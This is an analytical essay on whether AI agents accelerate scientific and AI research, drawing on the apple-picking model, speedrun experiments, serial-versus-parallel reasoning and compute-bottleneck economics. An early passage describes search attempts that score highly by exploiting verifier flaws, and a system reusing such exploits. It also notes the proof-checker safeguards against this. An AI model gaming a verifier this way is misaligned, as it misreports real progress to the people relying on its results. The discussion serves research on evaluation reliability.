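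People can't sort thousands of attempts either. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which 30 expert referees graded 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees for each. At two referees per proof, 25,600 attempts would need more than 50,000 reviews.

Formal proof checking answers much of this objection in mathematics. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But the statement needs checking only once, however many proofs are attempted, and only valid proofs have to be judged for importance, so failed attempts add no human work.

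Lean's proof checking doesn't extend to every mathematical question, because Lean's library lacks many of the definitions and earlier results that researchers rely on. The checking also gives a search little feedback on partial progress. TTT-Discover in its current form needs a continuous score, so it can't train on a verdict of valid or invalid.

More attempts also make flaws in a verifier more dangerous, because the coverage formula applies to false successes as well as real ones. If one attempt in 10,000 gets a high score by exploiting a flaw, 25,600 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one such result. A system that builds on its highest-scoring results may then reuse the exploit. Epoch's proof checker guards against this by checking that a submission hasn't changed the conjecture, redefined its terms or assumed the result.

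In the laboratory sciences, a computable score is often a rough substitute for what researchers want to know. The noise-removal task scores an algorithm by hiding some of the measured molecules and testing how well the algorithm predicts them. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed TTT-Discover's result, agreed that the algorithm did better on this measure but warned that this might not lead to new biological insights. More inference compute can keep raising the score, but only further biological tests can show whether the algorithm is more useful.

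## Why AI search may run quickly and then stall

Extra attempts stop helping once a system has found everything within its reach. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this idea as a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheaper and picks faster, but it can't reach the top branches. It may pick some low apples that people had missed, but then it runs out of apples it can reach.

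The apples represent possible improvements, such as changes that make a program run faster, and an apple's height represents how hard the improvement is to find. The robot represents an AI agent working alone. Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, had AI research in mind, but the model could describe many other searches.

### The model

Let *λ* be the share of improvements that are easy enough for agents to find. People find each remaining improvement, easy or hard, at a rate *H* per unit of spending. Agents find each easy one at a rate *A*. After someone has spent *h* on people and *a* on agents, the share of improvements still undiscovered is

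*λ* · e^(−*Hh* − *Aa*) + (1 − *λ*) · e^(−*Hh*).

The first term counts the easy improvements, which both people and agents can find. The second counts the hard ones, and spending more on agents does not reduce it.

Suppose agents can reach half of the improvements (*λ* = 0.5), and people have a rate of 1 and agents a rate of 10. One unit of spending on people then finds about 63% of the remaining improvements. The table shows the share still undiscovered.

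| Total spending | Agents alone | People alone | Agents up to 0.22, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 68% | 90% | 68% |
| 0.22 | 56% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 1.38 | 50% | 25% | 17% |

Agents stay ahead of people until spending reaches about 0.69. From there, doubling spending on agents adds almost nothing, while doubling spending on people cuts what remains from 50% to 25%. So one agent can match a week of a person's work even if two agents can't match two weeks.

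If both are available, the buyer should switch to people well before 0.69, because the choice depends on what the next unit of spending would find. Agents and people find equally much with the next unit when spending on agents reaches

*a* = (1/*A*) · ln[ *λ*(*A* − *H*) / ((1 − *λ*)*H*) ].

In the example this is ln(9)/10, or about 0.22. By then the agents have found eight ninths of what they can reach, and all further spending should go to people. The formula applies only if *λA* is greater than *H*. Agents that can reach only 5% of the improvements would not be worth using first, even though they work ten times as fast.

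Cunningham and Shetty's model differs from earlier ones mainly in tracking easy and hard improvements separately. In the example, if people alone have found half of the improvements, the rest are an even mix of easy and hard ones, but if agents alone have found half, nearly all the rest are hard. A model that measured progress with a single number would treat these cases as the same, even though agents could still make a lot of progress in the first and almost none in the second.

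### One jump per generation

Spending 0.22 on agents finds as much as spending 0.59 on people, so it saves 0.37. This saving happens only once, because after the switch to people each unit of spending finds 63% of what is left, just as it would have without the agents. If a laboratory spends one unit a year, the agents put it about four and a half months ahead, and its lead is the same ten years later.

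Most models of AI research predict a growing lead instead. In some, AI automates part of the work and makes human researchers more productive. If productivity rose by 50%, the laboratory would be six months ahead after one year and five years ahead after ten. In other models, AI systems can already do everything a researcher does, and progress makes them cheaper to run, so the research workforce keeps growing.

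The apple-picking model predicts another jump when a new generation of AI extends the agents' reach. Frequent jumps would be hard to tell from a lasting acceleration unless the agents' reach stopped growing. If each generation put the laboratory another four and a half months ahead and a new one arrived every six months, the laboratory would make 21 months of progress a year. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth, partly because companies release new models so often.

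Reach might keep growing without human help, because agents can work on AI itself. In the version of the model that covers this, agents find everything within their reach in each generation, and every discovery beyond a certain minimum extends the next generation's reach by *β*. If *f* is the density of improvements at the edge of the agents' current reach, progress sustains itself when

*β* · *f* > 1.

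If *βf* stays at 1.5, a gain in reach of 0.10 leads to gains of 0.15 and 0.225 in the next two generations. If it stays at 0.6, the next two gains are 0.06 and 0.036, and the total gain never exceeds 0.25. The density of improvements can vary with height, so agents could improve themselves quickly through a stretch with many improvements and then stall where they are sparse.

This condition assumes that no one has yet found the improvements just beyond the agents' reach. By the same equations, if people had already found half of them, *βf* would have to exceed 2. Cunningham and Shetty offer this part only as a proof of concept and have no measurements of *β* or *f*.

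### The early evidence

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks, offers some support. Agents scored higher than the experts on small time budgets and lower on large ones, roughly as the model predicts. But this could also happen if agents had no ceiling. If agents gained 10 points each time the budget doubled and people gained 10 points with each extra day, people would eventually overtake the agents even though the agents kept improving. RE-Bench is therefore good evidence that agents' returns diminish faster than people's, but weaker evidence that agents have a ceiling.

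Another example is autoresearch, an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In March 2026, he let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for about two days. It tested each change by training the model for about five minutes on one chip, and kept about 20 of the roughly 700 changes it tried. Fortune (2026) reports that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

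Most of the changes that worked were small adjustments to numerical settings, and some only changed the random seed. But the agent also found that one component lacked regularisation, a standard safeguard against overfitting. The skilled people who maintained the code had missed this. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not yet "novel, ground-breaking" research. This fits the idea that agents can find easy improvements that people have overlooked. It is weak evidence for or against a stall, because nobody can tell from a single two-day run how much another two days would have added.

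The nanoGPT speedrun has a much longer history. METR (2026) classified the speedrun's first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. The shallowest records came from steps such as updating a software library. The clearest breakthrough was Muon, a new method for adjusting the model during training. It cut the time by 21%, and developers later used it to train far larger models, including Kimi K2.

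Four of the 77 records credited an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and all borrowed or adapted existing ideas. One combined two operations to avoid storing intermediate results, which saved about 0.9%. Another came from a system that found the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months.

This is weak evidence that AI ideas are shallower than human ones. About a third of the records since January 2025 relied on ideas invented in the speedrun. If each AI record had the same chance of relying on such an idea, a set of four would include none about 20% of the time. METR found the AI records similar to a random selection of recent human ones. Nobody has published how many failed attempts preceded the AI records or how closely people directed the work.

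The classification also shows that shallow ideas can be valuable. The shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. Agents that could find only such ideas might therefore make a lot of progress in a little-studied field. Many of the early speedrun records applied published methods, and people had already used most of these before agents joined in.

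Terence Tao has described a similar pattern in mathematics. He said that AI had been good at going through the long tail of Erdős problems and solving the easiest. By his count, people had solved about fifty with AI help and about six hundred remained. He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high in a mountain range full of walls. They had cleared the lowest walls, and he thought the next big advance might let them clear a few more. Human mathematicians usually work in stages and identify partial results along the way, which he said the tools had been very bad at.

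If failures go unreported, published successes make AI look better than it is. Tao discussed this selection bias on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His count for the Erdős problems is more useful than a list of successes because it includes the problems that remain unsolved. But some of those may be within AI's reach and unsolved only because nobody has spent much compute on them.

Cunningham and Shetty's estimate of what agents can do is loose. In one place, they equate agents' work on heavily optimised algorithms with about a week of professional labour as of March 2026, and in another with around a month. They support the lower figure with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's judgement that AI had made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on one task. They describe the higher figure as a very loose reading of the evidence.

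### Longer runs on the speedrun

In July 2026, METR (2026) measured the agents' curve directly, in a study that Cunningham and Shetty co-wrote. Six models started from the speedrun's 78th record, of about 86 seconds, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR wanted to find each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. In the worked example, the horizon is 0.69.

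METR estimated the human curve by interviewing two prolific contributors and asking a language model to judge the effort behind each record. METR settled on about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% cut in training time. This rough figure leaves out most of the time people spent talking and thinking about ideas.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the code, but their gains disappeared when METR timed it again. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours, so even the best agent was worth less than the week of work that Cunningham and Shetty had suggested.

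The horizons depend heavily on the estimated human cost of a 1% improvement. If that cost were only $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would drop from $3,300 to $120, and if it were $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The starting code also included some improvements by earlier agents, which should make the horizons shorter, since those agents had probably already made some of the easier improvements.

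METR describes the agents' curves as typically L-shaped, with fast progress followed by very little. It also reports that the newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount each time their budget doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Under the apple-picking equation, the gain from each doubling should fall towards zero once the easy improvements are nearly gone. Steady gains could mean that the improvements within reach vary in difficulty, just as coverage can rise steadily when problems have very different chances of being solved. They could also mean that there is no fixed ceiling. A $10,000 run is too short to tell which explanation is right.

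The speedrun's maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the two best models' ideas, but called the ideas "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of which combined a few settings in different ways. The maintainer did like GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the model found by measuring how long each training step took.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran much longer searches on another speedrun track, which counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the training method. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

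The agents could read other people's entries, and they needed new human records to keep improving. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. They also weren't fully independent, since the team intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on their work.

Results were more favourable in a larger experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got the step count down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

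Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the next week or so. Its progress slowed sharply, to about 37 steps a day, but didn't stop. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful changes all resembled published ones. Fable 5 was also catching up with a record that people had already set, so its result is better evidence of skilful search than of an ability to go beyond the best human work.

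### Testing the assumptions

In the apple-picking model, each generation of agents has a fixed reach. Some evidence suggests that reach distinguishes one generation from the next. METR (2026) cites research in which newer models improved mainly by succeeding at more tasks and doing so more reliably, and less by doing the same tasks with fewer resources.

The August speedrun runs are harder to explain this way. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and the better ones got more out of them by experimenting more carefully. Weaker models often rejected an idea after one bad result or because of a bug in their code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made training worse individually but improved it together. A well-chosen pair could count as a higher apple, but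 then an agent's reach depends on its patience and experimental skill as well as the ideas it can think of.

The agents' reach may also grow even if the agents themselves don't improve. Agents in the May runs made further progress after people published new methods for them to combine and adjust. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the apple-picking model leaves this out. If every human discovery makes a few more easy improvements possible, agents will keep finding them after the first jump, but only for as long as people keep making discoveries.

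The equation also assumes that search is undirected, so people put equal effort into looking for every remaining improvement, including easy ones that agents could find. Cunningham and Shetty say it isn't clear whether their conclusions would change if people directed their attention, but in the worked example they could change a lot. Once agents have found most of the easy half, people who could recognise and ignore that half might put all their effort into the hard half and search it up to twice as fast. The benefit would then grow over time, even though the agents had stalled. Real researchers can probably direct their effort this way to some extent, since they can read what the agents have already tried.

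The model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, with no limit on experiments. Yet experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's runs. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, so the agents seem to have used experiments very inefficiently. METR thinks that better supporting software would cut the cost but probably not raise the largest speed-up the agents achieved. If so, wasteful experiments made the agents expensive but don't explain why their gains were small.

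The least realistic assumption is that agents never help people. If AI assistance raised the human rate in the example from 1 to 1.5, people would find hard improvements 50% faster for as long as they had it. The predicted one-time jump therefore applies only to agents working alone. METR expects people who use AI well to outperform either people or agents working alone, but it also cites evidence that people can do worse with AI than without it. It had no experiment that measured the curve for people and agents working together.

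### Results since April 2026

Progress in optimisation since April fits the model fairly well. By August, AI was credited with five speedrun records, but these had contributed only a small share of the speedrun's progress. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found no clear acceleration in any of the seven optimisation series it examined. The model could also explain why TTT-Discover's cheap gains didn't lead to faster progress overall, which puzzled METR. A new system can make the easy gains on a problem only once, so running it again adds much less.

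Results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with the view that AI finds only easy results. In April 2026, Thomas Bloom listed his choice of the ten most important Erdős problems. An OpenAI model soon disproved one of them, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable then found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. The mathematician Stephen Smale had included the conjecture in his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

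These results fit the model if newer systems have a much longer reach. But Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so no single success could contradict the model. An independent measure of difficulty, such as how long experts had worked on a problem, would make the claim about easy problems testable, and the Jacobian conjecture was not easy by that measure.

The prediction that repeated spending on the same system stops being worthwhile is easier to test. GPT-6 Astra's returns on the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures fell steeply after the main run, as predicted, but the apparent limit was temporary.

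The model would also no longer support switching from agents to people on a task if agents became better than people at every budget, because the two curves would no longer cross. Agents could still run out of improvements they can find, but hiring people would no longer be the remedy.

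## Whether faster reasoning speeds up discovery

Faster reasoning lets an agent make discoveries sooner, but it doesn't help once the agent has found everything within its reach. Running more agents might also bring discoveries sooner, so the value of speed depends partly on whether extra agents can substitute for it.

### Fifty times faster or fifty copies

One AI system thinking at 50 times a human researcher's speed does as much reasoning in a week as 50 copies thinking at the researcher's speed. But the fast system can follow a single line of argument that would take the researcher nearly a year, while each copy gets only a week into it.

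If the work is pure thought, the fast system can do the copies' tasks one after another, but the copies can't always do the fast system's work, because some reasoning can't be divided. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several people could share the work of an easy puzzle, because many blanks can be filled in independently. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so most of the helpers would have to wait.

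Complexity theory makes this distinction precise. Roughly, a problem is parallel if a circuit of manageable size can solve it in a number of successive steps that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of size one million, that might mean 20 or 400 steps instead of a million. Liu and colleagues call other problems "inherently serial", such as predicting the paths of colliding billiard balls, where each collision determines the next. Most computer scientists believe that some problems with reasonably fast solutions are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

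A language model takes a fixed number of successive steps to produce each token. When it writes out its reasoning, each new token can build on earlier ones, so longer reasoning allows more successive steps.

In research, the result of one test often determines which test to run next. AlphaEvolve reached its matrix algorithms through 15 successive rounds of edits, and the last round could not have started until the one before it finished, however many copies were running. This dependence is the main argument that sequential speed matters more than the number of copies.

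The theory gives this argument only limited support because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases researchers care about may be easier to divide or to solve approximately. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that for some very hard problems, the obstacle is the number of possibilities. Searching for a proof can be like this, and extra copies then help by trying more possibilities.

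### How much of the work is thinking

If thinking takes a share *p* of a project's total time and becomes *s* times faster, Amdahl's law, the formula for partial speed-ups, gives an overall speed-up of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speed-up with 50-fold faster thinking | Overall speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
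| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

If thinking takes half the time needed for a discovery, making it more than 50 times faster would bring almost no further benefit.

Some of the remaining time goes to experiments and some to administration. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists ethics approvals, data agreements between universities, hiring, visas and peer review, many of which take months or years no matter how fast the researchers think.

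*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that must come one after another, automating the routine work gives at most a tenfold speed-up, which would turn a century into ten years. That doesn't explain the lower end of Amodei's range. The 90% is also an assumption. More importantly, the tenfold limit applies to adding agents. Insight is a kind of thinking, so a system that had the same insights 50 times faster would also shorten the chain of insights.

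Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that each takes a fixed amount of work. In the more general model Benjamin Jones uses in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. The gain could also exceed the figures in the table if a fast system used its speed to design much better tests instead of finishing sooner.

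### The penalty for adding researchers

Many models of research assume that output grows as the number of researchers raised to some power *λ*, usually below 1 because people duplicate work and spend effort coordinating. In these models, 50 times as many researchers produce 50^λ times as much output.

| Exponent *λ* | Increase in output from 50 times as many researchers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50-fold |
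| 0.7 | 15-fold |
| 0.5 | 7-fold |
| 0.3 | 3-fold |

There is no obvious reason to apply this penalty to speed. If the same researchers all think 50 times faster, they have no more colleagues to coordinate with than before. Yet models often combine speed with the number of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats AI systems that get better and faster at research as a larger effective workforce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats gains in efficiency like growth in the number of AI researchers.

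Whether a model treats faster thinking as equivalent to more researchers can greatly change its estimate of research output. Suppose a laboratory replaces each researcher with 50 copies that each think 50 times faster. If *λ* is 0.5 and the model counts this as 2,500 times as many researchers, output rises 50-fold. If it applies the *λ* penalty only to the number of copies, output rises about 350-fold, provided nothing else limits the work.

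Nobody has a good estimate of *λ* for AI researchers. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post discussed below, assumes about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. It describes 0.4 as around the harshest penalty its author had heard of, a figure the author thought came from studies of software engineering. Those studies concern human teams, which may be a poor guide to copies of a model that can share code and records instantly.

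The economist Phil Trammell thinks no fixed exponent can be right for very large numbers of researchers, because any exponent above zero implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

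He proposes that useful research effort is set by whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the capacity to divide up and recombine the work. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until coordination improves. Some steps in an experiment also can't begin until earlier ones finish. Copies of a model tend to share the same biases, which could slow discovery, just as a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

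Trammell's target is the kind of model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where AI systems improve AI and progress feeds on itself. In his version, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling on useful researchers rises:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual prediction survives.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology they are improving, progress accelerates more gradually.
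- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The argument for a ceiling is convincing, but it doesn't show that research is near it. Trammell himself thinks that a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and that the switch to AI researchers could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. He says the relevant parameter "has barely been studied". If he's right about the ceiling, speed becomes more valuable relative to numbers as the number of copies grows, because faster thinking shortens steps that must be done in sequence, while adding copies doesn't.

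He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. The agents worked for 12 hours and shared notes on a forum. On all four tasks with the largest teams, scores rose at first as the team grew, but fell when it grew from 64 agents to 100.

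When the 100 agents were split into ten separate teams, the best team's result was 8% to 30% better than the single large team's. So the ceiling was real for this model, but a simple change in organisation raised it. The results don't give a value for *λ*, because nobody knows how much research one point on these tasks represents.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations* asks readers to imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an Nvidia H100 chip.

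| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

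AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as 50 years. The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock and an allowance for better coordination.

The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. Since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and the author's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why losing speed and staff would hurt so much more than gaining them would help.

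The instruction to ignore any advantage in serial *compute* is easy to misread. It means that AutomatedCorp can't use its 50 years to run a five-year training job, and that SlowCorp isn't penalized for having to finish its computing jobs within a week. The researchers' extra thinking time still counts, and is much of the point of the comparison.

Several commenters doubted the symmetry. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and one commenter argued that it would fail mainly because existing research methods are designed for far fewer. In a world where chips had always been this plentiful and labour this scarce, SlowCorp would have automated more of its experiments and done better. Nobody knows how much better, which makes the comparison much less convincing.

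One reply to this kind of objection is to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people. Human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp to them, and the aliens could likewise argue that more speed wouldn't help. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that human speed is special, but it can't show how large the gain from faster reasoning would be.

Another commenter thought that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and favored an estimate between 10-fold and 20-fold. The author answered that even with an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to making them about five times faster, on top of their existing 50-fold speedup. A third commenter pictured AutomatedCorp as having more people and more time to think between experiments, and suspected that the returns diminish quickly when people spend longer thinking about experimental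 design.

The thought experiment changes speed, numbers and quality together, so even a reader who accepts the 20-fold estimate can't tell how much of it comes from speed. Its estimates are also intuitions about imaginary companies. It's more useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs than for predicting a speed-up.

### How fast AI systems already work

People speak at about 3 tokens a second. Language models in 2025 wrote about 100 times as fast, by a rough estimate. One pass through a large model takes around 1 to 10 milliseconds, which allows 100 to 1,000 tokens a second. The comparison probably exaggerates the models' advantage in thinking, because people think faster than they speak and a model may write many words about something a person would see at a glance. Agents also spend time waiting for programs to run.

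Adding more chips lets a company run more copies of a model, but doesn't by itself make each copy faster. Liu and colleagues therefore call for chips with less delay between successive steps, such as the very large chips made by Cerebras. Running a model faster uses the hardware less efficiently, so a company that wants speed usually has to accept less reasoning in total.

Several recent advances took hours or days. Chen's agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea on their problems, and GPT-6 Astra settled two open Erdős conjectures within a limit of 72 hours each. If Astra reasoned 50 times faster, 72 hours of work would take less than an hour and a half. That would save less than three days on each conjecture, and both had been open for years. The saving would be much larger for a long series of results in which each depended on the last.

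Astra's failed attempts in the main run all cost about the same, which suggests that they ended at the spending limit. A faster Astra would have reached that limit sooner without finding more proofs.

### Long chains against parallel attempts

Several studies have compared one long chain of reasoning with many short ones at equal compute. In *L1* (2025), taking a majority vote among short chains was almost always worse than using one longer chain with the same number of tokens. In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), repeatedly refining an answer beat voting by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points on difficult science questions, with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that voting also did much worse than sequential reasoning on tasks with many dependent steps.

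*Let Me Think!* (2025) uses theory and tests on graph problems to argue that one long chain of reasoning can accomplish as much as exponentially many short ones.

Other results favour parallel attempts. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), splitting 16,000 tokens among parallel chains of reasoning gave about 22% and 47% higher accuracy than two methods that made a single chain use the whole budget. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* that models did better in mathematics and programming when they wrote solutions independently than when they wrote them one after another with the earlier ones in view.

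Gu and colleagues traced most of the gap to a lack of exploration. Models that were given their earlier solutions produced less reasoning and often repeated themselves, and in one case Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same failing program three times. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code barely changed accuracy, so long input alone wasn't the main problem. But the study compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, so the sequential method also used less reasoning.

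Several of these comparisons used majority voting, which would usually miss a rare discovery. When Gu and colleagues instead assumed a perfect verifier in mathematics, the advantage of parallel reasoning remained or grew.

Long-running agents show a similar weakness. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with four separate agents on the same total budget. The four agents did better on three of four tasks and no better on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. As sessions grew longer, agents reasoned less and made smaller edits.

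Tan and colleagues then tested a single agent that had stopped making progress on a programming contest. Letting it make another 30 proposals improved its score by 1.6%. Restarting it with only its best program improved the score by 4.5%, at about half the cost. The accumulated history was therefore much of the problem, and a fast system could also erase its history.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested a research agent from Meta on 30 machine-learning competitions. Each worker had its own chip and could build on the others' programs. With 24 chip-hours in total, eight workers running for 3 hours had an average percentile rank of 59.9 among competition entries, and one worker running for 24 hours had 56.8. That difference could be chance, but it grew to 7.5 points at 144 chip-hours. The researchers fitted the results for *N* workers after *t* hours with the formula

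score = 100 · *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 · log₁₀(2.631*t* + 1) · log₁₀(4.854*N* + 1).

According to this formula, eight workers take a little over four hours to reach the score that one worker reaches in 72, which is about 17 times faster with only eight times the workers. Running workers in parallel therefore carried no penalty in this range. This result depended on workers building on one another's programs. When they couldn't, eight workers scored only 65.2 after 72 hours, compared with 63.5 for one.

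None of these studies varies speed alone. They vary how long agents work, how many agents there are, or how agents divide a fixed amount of reasoning. *AutoScientists* (2026) measures progress per experiment instead of over time, to separate the effect of organising agents into teams from the effect of more hardware. A direct test would run the same model at different speeds, with the same deadline and the same computing power for experiments.

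When Wang and colleagues had an agent classify the nodes of a network, extending its session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than one. The longer session doubled the time for both thinking and testing, so doubling only the agent's thinking speed in a 6-hour session would probably have raised the score by no more than 0.7 points. This is a rough inference from one small model on one task, and a model that kept making progress over long sessions could gain much more from speed.

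## When experiments set the pace

Amdahl's law doesn't allow for the possibility that a researcher who thinks harder needs fewer tests. Economists have a formula for how far one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as tests. People who study AI progress have used it to ask how much AI research would speed up if reasoning became almost unlimited while the number of chips stayed the same.

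### The ceiling on progress

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. Let *L* be the amount of reasoning that goes into research, *K* the experimental compute and *Y* the pace of progress, all measured relative to today, so that each starts at 1. Then

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

The weight *α* sets how much each input matters at the start. If it is 0.5, one percent more of either input raises the pace by about half a percent. *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1, extra reasoning can fully make up for missing chips. As *ρ* becomes very negative, the pace comes to depend only on the scarcer input. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), and call the inputs complements if *σ* is below 1, or equivalently if *ρ* is below 0.

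Suppose *ρ* is negative, compute stays at 1 and reasoning grows without limit. The term *L*^*ρ* then shrinks to zero, which leaves

*Y* = *α*^(1/*ρ*).

With equal weights and *ρ* = −0.4, the ceiling is 2^2.5, so unlimited reasoning would make progress only about 5.7 times as fast as today. With *ρ* = −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. At *ρ* = 0, the formula becomes *Y* = *K*^*α* · *L*^(1−*α*), which has no ceiling.

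| *ρ* | *σ* | Pace with 10 times the reasoning | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Returns to reasoning diminish long before the pace of discovery reaches its ceiling. With *ρ* = −0.4 and 1,000 times today's reasoning, another 1% of reasoning raises the pace by only 0.06%. The ceiling itself rises in proportion to experimental compute.

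Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used this argument against the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of *σ* for AI research, so it borrowed a value of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. It also noted that, of the software fields it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both about three to four times a year. This would be expected if progress needed experiments, but rising investment could have caused both.

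Some models of AI progress don't include limits on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, leaves experimental compute to later research, so we can't tell from its conditions for an explosion whether a shortage of experiments would prevent one.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI research. In studies of factories, the ratio of labour to capital often varied about twofold, while automation could multiply the reasoning that goes into AI research by thousands.

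Most of these studies also cover short periods. Over longer periods, estimates of *ρ* are closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become abundant. A lab that suddenly had a million AI researchers might waste most of them at first, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems could redesign the lab's methods within days or weeks.

The factory studies measure the effect of having more workers, but AI systems that do research could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, though eight guesses are weak evidence. If that estimate is right, a ceiling of 5.7 must be too low, because better staff alone would speed up progress by more than that.

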